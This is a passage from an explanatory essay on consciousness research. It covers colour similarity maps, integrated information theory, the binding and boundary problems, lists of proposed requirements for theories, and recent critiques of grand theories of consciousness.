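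Attention can affect similarity ratings more than age does. In *Qualia structures collapse for geometric shapes, but not faces*, groups of 13 or 14 people rated the similarity of faces, rotated letters or two-coloured discs, sometimes while attending to something else. The similarity maps for faces still matched well when attention was poor, but those for letters and discs collapsed. The letters may have looked less distinct, or people may have experienced them normally but without enough access to compare them. Similarity ratings are reports, so the dispute between Block and his critics applies to them too.

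### Looking for the map in the brain

Brouwer and Heeger (2009) used fMRI to record activity in the visual areas of people looking at different colours. They could identify the colour most accurately from activity in the primary visual cortex. But colours that looked alike produced the most similar activity in two later visual areas, V4 and VO1, rather than in the primary visual cortex. In V4 and VO1, the patterns of activity followed the order of the colour circle.

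So the brain area that reveals most about which colour is on the screen is not necessarily the one that reflects how colours look. This gives researchers a stricter test for a neural correlate of colour experience, whose activity should preserve the similarities between colours as well as distinguish them. Fleming and Shea (2024) cite further evidence that similarity in the brain reflects similarity in experience, including for shape. Still, the visual cortex might represent the same similarities between colours when a person is not conscious of them.

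Brains also seem to represent colours in similar ways. Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels recorded the brain activity of 15 people looking at reds, greens and yellows. Science News' *Your red is my red, at least to our brains* reports that they could use other people's recordings to predict which colour someone was seeing. Bartels said the findings cannot show how it feels to see red.

People with similar brain responses to simple colours can also disagree about the colour of a particular object. Smithsonian magazine's *Do we see the same colors as others?* gives the example of a dress in a 2015 photograph, which looked blue and black to some people and white and gold to others. Bartels attributes the disagreement to differences in how their brains adjusted for the lighting.

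Oizumi, Lim and Kanai (2026), in *Principal bundle geometry of qualia*, try to explain why the maps have the shapes they do. When a cat moves to the right, the pattern of activity in early visual areas shifts with it, while activity in some later areas still indicates a cat. They propose that the changes a sense can track in this way help determine what its experiences are like. Changes in hue eventually lead back to the starting point, whereas in their model pitch can keep rising. This might help explain why colours and sounds feel so different.

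The theory predicts that two people whose brains track the same changes will have similarly shaped maps of attributes such as hue and location, though their maps of things they have learned to recognise, such as cats and dogs, could differ. Oizumi and colleagues also cite in support experiments in which researchers rerouted signals from ferrets' eyes to the auditory cortex. The results suggest that the character of a sense depends on how its circuits work rather than where they are, although the researchers could observe only the ferrets' brains and behaviour.

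Symmetry can't be the whole explanation, because equally spaced colours are hard to tell apart by their distances alone. If hues formed a perfect circle, rotating it would put green in red's place without changing any distances. The circle might explain why hue differs from pitch, but not why red looks red rather than green. Oizumi and colleagues treat perfect symmetry as an idealisation and accept that real perceptual spaces are noticeably lopsided. A structuralist would therefore have to use those irregularities to explain much of the difference between one colour and another.

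### Why space feels extended

Similarity maps describe relations between experiences, but in integrated information theory (IIT), the quality of an experience depends on the structure within it. Haun and Tononi (2019) used visual space as their main example because people can partly analyse it by introspection. Even a blank wall looks spread out. They argued that this feeling involves countless spots of different sizes that overlap, contain one another and combine into larger spots. A spot's location, size and distance from other spots follow from these relations.

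They then simulated a simple network whose units were connected like a grid and used IIT to work out its cause-effect structure. The causes and effects of groups of units overlapped and combined much as the spots did. In a row of three units, for example, the first two and the last two overlap at the middle unit and together make up the whole row. Haun and Tononi concluded that spatial experience depends on brain areas with grid-like connections. They predicted that changing those connections would warp the space a person experiences, even if the neurons' activity stayed the same.

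This explains more than a correlation would, because each feature of spatial experience corresponds to a particular feature of the network's causes and effects. But the explanation still depends on Haun and Tononi's description of experience. Someone who thinks a wall looks extended because of how a person could move their eyes or hands across it would search for a different structure in the brain. The explanation also relies on IIT's disputed claim that an experience is identical to its causal structure.

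Supporters of IIT have since extended the account to experience in general. *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* (2026) describes the experience of a hand on a book as containing the hand, the book and the relation between them. The paper holds that an experience feels the way it does because of its own structure, not because of how it compares with other experiences.

Colour is a harder case. Hendren and colleagues defend the claim that "all quality is structure", but they acknowledge that nobody can break redness into parts by introspection, and they call the structure that IIT assigns to a colour "just a placeholder for now". They suggest calculating cause-effect structures for the groups of neurons that support colour experience, then checking whether the similarities between those structures match the similarities people report between colours. This would be a useful test, but researchers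 do not yet know exactly which neurons to use, and the calculation would be very demanding. IIT's most detailed account so far is of space, which already seems to have parts. Its account of red, the standard example of a quality that structure leaves out, is much less detailed.

### Structure without experience

A system could apparently have the right structure without experiencing anything. *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* compares human colour judgements with those of the language model GPT-4. The structure of GPT-4's judgements matched that of people with typical colour vision, but not that of colour-blind people. Kawakita and colleagues use this result to illustrate why matching structure is not enough, and they do not conclude that language models see colours.

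Hendren and colleagues raise a related difficulty, which the mathematician Max Newman described in 1928. If any relations count, almost anything can have a given structure. Someone could label three teaspoons "red", "orange" and "blue" and stipulate that the distances between them are 1, 4 and 5. Structuralists must therefore specify which relations count. If they choose how similar experiences seem, the teaspoons no longer qualify, but the map then presupposes experience and can't explain why there is any. Supporters of IIT choose cause and effect, which makes the structure a real feature of a physical system. They can also say that GPT-4's colour map describes only its answers, while the computer running it has a quite different causal structure.

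Another reply limits what structure has to explain. Oizumi and colleagues apply their theory only to systems that are already conscious, and say that having the right symmetries does not make a system conscious. Structure might then explain why seeing red differs from seeing blue or hearing a note, while another theory explains why there is any experience at all. This is reasonable, but it leaves the central question of the hard problem unanswered. Chalmers could accept it, because his principle of structural coherence also assumes that there is experience.

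A more ambitious structuralist can reply that a map of colour similarity is only a small part of the structure. Red is also related to emotions, memories, sounds and everything else a person can experience. Kawakita and colleagues expect additional relations to identify each experience more precisely. A system that matched a person in every respect would also be much more like a person than GPT-4 is. But a zombie would match a person in every physical and functional respect, so this reply works only if zombies are impossible.

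Illusionists think that structure leaves nothing out, and that people believe red has a further, simple quality because introspection is limited. Supporters of integrated information theory also think that red has structure introspection can't reach, but they use this structure to explain a real quality. If illusionists are right, researchers need to explain only how red relates to other colors and why people believe there is more to red than that. Experiments in which people rate how similar colors look can't show whether illusionists are right, because people would give the same ratings either way.

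## Proposed requirements for a scientific theory of experience

Oizumi and colleagues can leave the existence of experience for another theory to explain only if their own theory does not have to explain it. Researchers disagree about whether a theory of experience must do this, and about much else it should achieve. According to *Methodological issues in consciousness research*, such disagreements keep the field from even starting to choose among its roughly two dozen viable theories. They also make it easy to judge a theory by whatever standard favors it. *Comparing theories of consciousness* cites Irvine's complaint that researchers often use scientific methods after the fact to support what they already assumed.

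One remedy is to write the requirements down first. Percy's *Can Lists of Requirements Help Consciousness Research Navigate Its Epistemological Quandaries?* (2025), which PhilArchive summarises, identified five papers that listed requirements. Together they contained 19 different items, but the longest list had only 11. Percy considered the lists a promising start but insufficient. Closer To Truth's *Mitchell's 15 Questions* presents another list, by the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell, who thinks that a coherent framework accommodating all 15 questions would be a theory of consciousness.

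### What different researchers require

In 1995, Chalmers wanted a theory to specify which physical systems have experiences, which of their physical properties matter, and what experience each system should have. Because he did not expect experiments to be conclusive, he also wanted to judge theories by their simplicity, internal coherence, fit with other sciences, ability to reproduce the familiar features of our own experience, and even common sense.

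David Pearce proposed a more demanding list, which Andrés Gómez-Emilsson set out in Qualia Computing's *Raising the Table Stakes for Successful Theories of Consciousness* (2017). By this list, a theory should explain why consciousness exists at all, how a person can experience several things at once, how consciousness affects behaviour, and why it comes in so many varieties, such as colours, smells and emotions. The requirement about behaviour comes from the difficulties facing epiphenomenalism.

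Gómez-Emilsson added that a theory must make risky predictions, meaning ones that would probably fail if the theory were false. Suppose someone gives a theory a 10% chance of being true, and the theory makes a certain result 90% likely. If the result would be 80% likely even if the theory were false, observing it raises the theory's chance only to 11%. If it would be just 5% likely, the chance rises to 67%. By this standard, Cogitate's success in identifying faces from activity in the posterior cortex did not help decide between the workspace theory and IIT, because supporters of both had expected it.

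Pearce's own theory shows how hard the four questions are. He holds that reality consists of experiences and that physics describes how they change, so asking why consciousness exists amounts to asking why anything exists. He thinks a person's experience at a given moment is a network of quantum entanglement, a physical connection that supposedly makes it a single thing. In his view, experience has effects because nothing else exists that could have any. He has not explained why experience has its particular varieties, but he expects that someone will eventually find a "Rosetta Stone" for translating patterns of entanglement into colours and smells. Gómez-Emilsson concedes that, even on this theory, it is hard to see how the particular feel of an experience could affect what happens.

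Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020), in *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness*, had different aims. They left the hard problem aside and wanted to know how experiments could count for or against a theory. They suspected that so many incompatible theories had survived because researchers lacked strict criteria, and proposed four:

- Comparison with unconscious processing: the theory should explain cases such as masking, where the brain processes a picture that the person sees on some trials and misses on others.
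- The unfolding argument: if the theory ties consciousness to causal structure, its supporters should explain how any experiment could test it, given that a network without feedback could behave identically.
- Small and large networks: supporters should decide whether a network of fewer than ten neurons is conscious if it meets the theory's conditions. If it is, they also need to explain which of the countless similar networks in a brain has the person's experience.
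- Other systems: the theory should specify which systems are conscious besides people who are awake.

To illustrate the last criterion, Doerig and colleagues pointed out that Microsoft Word runs on several operating systems. A complete description of the Windows version would not show which of its features a program needs to be Word. Similarly, a theory might correctly identify the part of the human brain that supports consciousness without showing whether an animal that lacks that part could be conscious. They also cited a man who lived a normal life with a greatly reduced volume of brain tissue, a case that makes it risky to define consciousness by standard anatomy.

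In their review, Seth and Bayne similarly favoured theories precise enough to test and broad enough to cover both particular experiences and overall states such as sleep.

Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Minimal Set of Questions for Theories of Consciousness*, think projects that compare theories, such as Cogitate, have run into difficulty partly because the rival theories were meant to explain different things. They want every theory to answer questions on the same seven topics: subjective experience, the self, causation, states of consciousness, functions, contents, and application to different kinds of system. They tried to choose questions that favour no particular theory and have some connection with observable facts.

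One unusual proposed requirement concerns the self: a theory should explain why the subject who has the experiences is also the one who initiates the actions. People normally take this for granted, but when "I" and "my body" seem separate, doctors may suspect a neurological disorder.

Most of the requirements on these lists concern what a theory should explain: why experience exists, why it has its particular qualities, what unites it and sets its limits, what it does, and how being awake differs from dreamless sleep. The others concern how to test a theory, either by deriving predictions that do not follow from rival theories or by applying it to animals, machines and other nonhuman systems.

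### Whether the hard problem belongs on the list

Pearce requires a theory to solve the hard problem, while Doerig and colleagues leave the problem out of their requirements. Chalmers did not require a complete solution, because he was willing to take the existence of experience as basic.

Ohmura and Kuniyoshi doubt that anyone could test a theory that addressed only the hard problem, but they still expect any viable theory to account for how experience arises. It is not clear what this requirement rules out. When they apply their questions to their own theory, the Dual-Laws Model, they acknowledge that it does not directly explain the nature of subjective experience.

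Ohmura and Kuniyoshi's model distinguishes two kinds of cause. In a heating system, a draught changes the temperature that the thermostat detects, while turning the dial changes how the thermostat responds to any temperature. They associate consciousness with something like the second kind, in which a brain's higher-level organisation changes how its neurons behave. This might explain how higher levels of organisation could have effects of their own, but it leaves open why such effects should feel like anything. Without further conditions, a heating system with an automatic timer might also seem to qualify as conscious.

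A weaker version of the constraint would be easier to apply. It would require a theory's supporters to state whether they identify experience with a brain process, link the two by a basic law, or deny that experience has the qualities it seems to have. This would not solve the hard problem, but it would answer Chalmers's complaint that researchers often explain something other than experience.

Part of the disagreement is about what a good explanation must do. According to McKilliam, a good explanation locates something among its causes and effects and gives people a sense that they understand it. Most of Ohmura and Kuniyoshi's questions are about causes and effects, whereas answering Pearce's question about why consciousness exists would also require giving people that sense of understanding. A theory could therefore do well on one list and badly on the other even if everyone agreed on the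 evidence.

The lists also conflict over experiments. Doerig and colleagues require a comparison between conscious and unconscious processing because researchers may otherwise be studying something that merely accompanies consciousness. Their example is the Hermann grid, in which people see dark spots where white lines cross on a black background. Simple processing in the eye or the visual cortex might create the spots, even though they exist only for the viewer and so seem closely tied to consciousness. Such processing would change what the person sees without taking them from unconscious to conscious, just as holding up five fingers instead of two would.

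This criterion is reasonable if the aim is to learn what makes processing conscious. It is a poor rule for studying quality, because comparing the experience of red with that of blue requires a person to be conscious of both. Research on how similar colours look to each other would have difficulty meeting it, although such research bears directly on Pearce's question about varieties of experience. Doerig and colleagues allow exceptions if there is a principled argument that the research concerns consciousness itself. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi go further and decline to assume the distinction between conscious and unconscious processing, since researchers often define it in terms of their own theories.

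Chalmers's preference for simple laws is also hard to reconcile with the criterion about small networks. The simpler the condition for consciousness, the more likely it is that a few neurons will meet it. Doerig and colleagues object that no experiment could show which small networks are conscious, so any dividing line would be arbitrary. But without such an experiment, it is also hard to be sure that small networks are not conscious. The criterion is better used to demand that a theory's supporters accept its consequences than to reject the theory.

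### What unites an experience

Someone sitting in a garden might see a blue chair, smell cut grass and feel a twinge of back pain all at once. Different groups of neurons process the chair, the smell and the pain, but one person experiences them together. The phenomenal binding problem is to explain how this happens.

The unity of experience differs from the binding of colours to shapes that interested Crick and Koch, which a brain can do unconsciously. Doerig and colleagues cite evidence that an unseen object can still affect people's responses as a whole object, which suggests that the brain has already combined its parts. So even a complete account of how the brain combines blue with the shape of a chair might not explain why anyone experiences the chair together with a smell and a pain. Klein and Barron put this relation between whole and parts at the core of the mystery, because a sensation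 is conscious only for someone, who is in turn made up of parts.

Explaining binding creates a further problem, known as the boundary problem. If experiences belong together whenever the processes behind them affect one another, the chair, the smell and the pain would be united. But brains also interact with bodies, and people with one another, so there would be no obvious place to stop. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *Don't forget the boundary problem!*, credit the philosopher Gregg Rosenberg with the first detailed treatment, although the physicist Erwin Schrödinger had asked in 1951 why unified consciousness appears at the level of his body rather than that of his cells or of the state he lived in. Researchers have paid the problem little attention. When Gómez-Emilsson and Percy searched a database of academic papers in 2023, they found 92 about consciousness and the binding problem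 but only five that mentioned the boundary problem, three of them relevant.

A theory that draws a subject's boundary where interactions become weak has to explain why nature would use one threshold and not another. Suppose two groups of neurons have connections of strength 10 within each group and strength 2 between them. If binding requires a strength of at least 1, the groups form one subject, and if it requires at least 5, they form two. Connection strength also varies within any real brain, so a threshold low enough to keep a whole person together might include things outside the person, while a higher one might split the person up.

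Gómez-Emilsson and Percy divide the boundary problem into five:

- why some things are part of a person's experience while others are entirely outside it
- why the experience belongs to the person, and not to smaller parts of the brain
- why it does not belong to something larger, such as a choir or a city
- why people cannot normally share in one another's experiences
- how the boundary can shift from moment to moment while the person seems to have one continuous experience

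A theory can solve some of these problems and not others. If consciousness depends on connections between neurons, the lack of such connections between people explains why their experiences are private, but not why a brain should contain only one subject. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy mention studies of conjoined twins that suggest privacy may not be absolute.

Workspace theorists can say that whatever the workspace broadcasts belongs to one experience. If they define the workspace as a network in the human brain, the definition sets a boundary but gives no guidance about other systems. If they count anything that broadcasts information, they have to account for smaller networks that also do so. Doerig and colleagues estimate that a brain contains billions of these networks, and add that the immune system might qualify too.

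IIT has the most developed answer. By its exclusion postulate, only the group of units with the highest φ is conscious, so IIT doesn't need an arbitrary threshold. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy ask what would happen if damage to the cortex lowered its φ below that of some module in the cerebellum. The postulate implies that consciousness would move to that module, yet people seem to lose consciousness instead. Supporters could reply that another part of the brain does become conscious but leaves no memory the patient could later report. This reply is consistent with the theory but very hard to check.

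In the current version of IIT, part of a network can have a higher φ than the whole, as in the three-unit example given earlier. This version therefore avoids a further objection from Doerig and colleagues, who suggest that IIT might make only the whole universe conscious, on the grounds that a system always has at least as much integrated information as its parts.

Other theorists identify experience with the electromagnetic field that the brain's electrical activity produces. A field is physically continuous, so it seems well suited to binding, but it has no edge and only weakens with distance. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy propose that parts of the brain's field might close off into separate pockets. Such a pocket could have the sharp boundary that the binding account lacks, much as a balloon's inside stays separate from its outside when the balloon is stretched. But researchers still have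 to show that brains contain such pockets, that they are the right size, and that people's experience changes with them. The proposal also assumes that fields can be conscious.

### Doubts about unity

A theory has to explain unity only if experience is unified. Ludwig (2025), in *Against the Search for a General Theory of Consciousness*, compares total experience at any moment to a galaxy of largely disconnected constellations. When objects move quickly, people report that their colours seem detached, because the brain takes longer to process colour than motion. In 1997, Moutoussis and Zeki used a timing difference of this kind to argue that the brain may contain many separate consciousnesses.

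Ludwig also mentions experiments in which people repeat random syllables while searching for something on a screen. The talking makes the search harder, and Ludwig takes the two to be conscious processes that remain unintegrated. This is weak evidence against IIT, because processes that interfere with each other affect each other, which is roughly what integration means in that theory. The colours are a better example, but a person can experience a colour and an object as separate while experiencing both at once, and the phenomenal binding problem is about how they are experienced together.

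Sceptics can say that the unity of experience, or the sharp boundary around it, is an illusion. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy reply that an experience of unity would itself have to combine several pieces of information. An illusionist would not accept this, because a brain could presumably judge that its experience is unified without having a unified experience. The illusionist would still have to explain why people make that judgement, but this is an easier task.

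### How the leading theories compare

The table compares six approaches against the sorted demands. "An identity" means an approach's supporters claim that experience is the same thing as some process or structure. The other entries are judgements about how much an approach explains if its main claims are true.

| Demand | GNWT | Recurrent processing | Higher-order theories | Predictive processing | IIT | Illusionism |
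|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why experience exists | An identity | An identity | Open | Open | An identity | Not needed, on this view |
| Why it has its qualities | Little | Little | Some | Some | Some | Only why people believe in them |
| Unity and boundaries | Some | Little | Little | Little | Most detailed | Little |
| What experience does | Clear | Fairly clear | Disputed | Unclear | Disputed | Clear |
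| Waking, sleep and anaesthesia | Some | Some | Little | Little | Detailed | Little |
| Distinctive predictions | Yes, some failed | Yes, hard to interpret | Yes, partly tested | Few about consciousness | Yes, some failed | Few |
| Application beyond humans | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Precise, but nobody can calculate it | Unclear |

Some would dispute the entry for GNWT in the row on why experience exists. *Illuminating consciousness* classifies GNWT as mainly a theory of access, and recurrent processing theory as a theory of the mechanisms of perceptual awareness. On this classification, neither aims chiefly to explain why there is experience. Dehaene and Lamme both described more ambitious aims in the debate that Mudrik and colleagues published. The table follows them because each identifies experience with a brain process, though experiments have not established either identity.

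Illusionism gets an unusual entry in that row because its supporters reject the demand. They may be right that no theory needs to meet it, or they may be leaving out the main thing to explain. Scoring illusionism as a success or a failure here would mean taking a side in that dispute.

Predictive processing makes some progress on explaining quality through its models of hallucinations, as do higher-order theories through Fleming's suggestion about how the brain compares experiences. IIT's supporters have a detailed account of why space feels extended but only a placeholder for colour. Recurrent processing theory explains how the brain organises what people see, but not how it looks to them.

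The answers in the row on what experience does depend heavily on what each theory identifies experience with. If experience is global broadcast, it lets people reason about what they see and act on it. Illusionists can also point to a useful function, such as that of the model which, in Graziano's theory, the brain uses to control attention. The higher-order theories are harder to assess, because on those theories the brain can use information without a higher-order state, and it is unclear whether the monitoring Lau describes requires experience. Under IIT, experience has causes and effects by definition, yet a feedforward copy of a conscious system could behave the same way without being conscious.

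IIT accounts best for states of consciousness because Φ should fall when the brain's activity becomes less integrated. Dehaene has applied the workspace theory to sleep, and Lamme points to the loss of feedback under anaesthesia. Doerig and colleagues mention the possibility that attention schema theorists could explain changes of state by changes in how the brain models attention.

Doerig and colleagues' assessment is most useful for the last row. They reviewed 13 theories and found that supporters often solve a problem with one criterion in a way that creates a problem with another. For example, if a higher-order thought is one stage of a computation monitoring another, a very simple program could have one. Supporters can reply that it is a thought in the ordinary human sense, but then they can no longer use the theory to tell which other creatures could have them. Supporters of the workspace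 theory, predictive processing and the attention schema theory face similar choices.

IIT avoids this choice because its supporters accept that very small systems can be conscious, and it gives a definite answer for any system to which the calculation applies. But this approach leads to difficulties with the unfolding argument and with the calculation itself. Doerig and colleagues did not want theories discarded for failing a criterion, and no theory in the table is best overall. An approach that best accounts for unity may seem hopeless to someone who wants to test it on a brain.

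### Whether to stop looking for grand theories

Some researchers think the search for such a theory is a mistake. In October 2026, the neuroscientists Melvyn Goodale, a former president of the field's main scientific association, and Adrian Owen, its president-elect, published *Have Grand Theories of Consciousness Earned Their Keep?* in the journal *Neuron*. They had circulated drafts under the working title "All Theories of Consciousness Are Bullshit". They and many others also wrote *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?*, the 2025 critique of IIT, but their new paper criticizes IIT's rivals too.

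In *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?*, Highfield (2026) approvingly describes Goodale and Owen's argument that the theories' central claims are often "too vague, too flexible, or too metaphysical to fail decisively". When a prediction fails, supporters blame how the theory was applied or say that the prediction holds only under certain conditions. Cogitate challenged predictions of both theories but left both largely intact. The word "consciousness" adds to the problem because people use it for being awake, noticing their surroundings and having a sense of self.

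Goodale and Owen's main example of a better approach is the tennis experiment by Owen's team, which began with the practical question of whether a scanner could detect awareness that doctors had missed. The result changed the ethical debate about withdrawing care, and no grand theory had predicted it. They add that physics also began with careful observations, such as those of falling bodies and planets. They want researchers to collect better data first and build new theories from it.

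The criticism that these theories are too flexible is largely fair. After Cogitate, GNWT's supporters described the workspace's activity differently than they had in their earlier protocol. But the claim about useful results is too strong. The perturbational complexity index, which suggested that some unresponsive patients may be conscious, came from an idea in IIT, and the index can be useful even if IIT is false.

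Owen's method also cannot show whether an infant, a snail or a patient who fails the test feels pain. More data will not answer those questions unless we have reason to think that a particular kind of brain activity accompanies experience, and such a reason is at least the beginning of a theory. Goodale and Owen do not oppose theories as such, so their disagreement with someone like Seth is partly about timing. Seth thinks Cogitate was worthwhile because it made both camps state their claims more precisely.

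### Whether a general theory is possible

Ludwig makes the stronger claim that nobody will ever find a general theory of consciousness. Such a theory would have to pick out features that distinguish conscious processes from unconscious ones, and it would have to cover every conscious system. A gardener can tell a dwarf carnation from other flowers by its arrangement of petals, but that arrangement only identifies carnations. Photosynthesis doesn't help the gardener, since all the flowers use it. Ludwig thinks theories of consciousness face the same difficulty, because features distinctive enough to identify some conscious processes will be missing from others.

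The essay supports this with counterexamples. Block has argued that infants experience colours without broadcasting them or representing their own mental states. They show other signs of experience, such as getting used to a colour they have seen repeatedly. Ludwig adds the pleasant tingles that some people get from soft sounds, which seem to occur while their focal attention is elsewhere. If these are experiences without broadcast, GNWT is not true of all experience.

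Ludwig argues that researchers should keep the theories but treat broadcast, self-monitoring and integration as markers, each of which can indicate experience in some systems even if it is absent from others. A doctor, for example, could use one marker for an unresponsive adult and another for an infant. Biyu He reaches a related conclusion from neuroscience and doubts that seeing, feeling, knowing and willing all share one mechanism.

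This is a sensible way to work while the theories remain unsettled, but it does not show that a general theory is impossible. The counterexamples assume that the infant or the tingling listener has an experience without broadcast, which GNWT's supporters would deny. To choose markers, researchers also need some reason to trust getting used to a colour as a sign of experience more than, say, turning towards a light. Different mechanisms might also share some more abstract feature, as birds and aeroplanes fly by different means but obey the same laws of aerodynamics. Ludwig is right that combining theories is no easy solution, because a theory that includes every process associated with experience may become a long list with no unifying principle.

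Eric Schwitzgebel raises a more cautious objection in *Three Epistemic Problems for Any Universal Theory of Consciousness* (2025), which concerns theories meant to cover all animals, all possible AI systems and all possible aliens. People presumably know through introspection that they are conscious, but they have no similar access to an octopus or a machine. Schwitzgebel expects a wide range of theories to remain plausible for the foreseeable future. Unlike Ludwig's claim, this means one of them could be right without anyone being able to show it.

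### Leaving experience out

Yang (2026), in *Conscious Access as Continuous-to-Discrete Translation*, accepts that the question of experience is real but thinks researchers would make more progress by modelling conscious access alone. Newton described gravity mathematically without speculating about what lay behind it, and early geneticists studied genes without knowing what they were made of. Yang suggests treating conscious access as a computation in the same way.

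On this proposal, the brain uses two formats. One is continuous, so a person catching a ball can track every small change in its path. The other consists of separate symbols, such as the categories "ball" and "bird", which the person can use in language and planning. Conscious access is the translation from the continuous format to the symbolic one, plus a link from the symbols back to what the person perceives. Yang predicts that when people become conscious of something, brain activity will change from a pattern of gradual similarities to one of distinct categories.

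Researchers can test that prediction, which is a considerable advantage. But it may be hard to reconcile with colour experiments, because people can consciously judge that one red is slightly closer to orange than another. Yang might answer that the link back to the continuous format preserves such differences. If so, the theory needs to specify how much of the original pattern should remain, or it will face the same complaint about flexibility that Goodale and Owen make about its rivals.

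Yang does not present this as a theory of experience, so it meets the condition Chalmers set for such work. But the historical examples give less support than they seem to. A gene is whatever passes on hereditary traits, so geneticists were already studying what they eventually explained. Newton's law was about gravity itself, and it gave the strength of the attraction between bodies even though Newton could not explain why they attract. The closest equivalent for consciousness would be a law specifying which experience goes with which brain process, and a theory of access alone does not include one.
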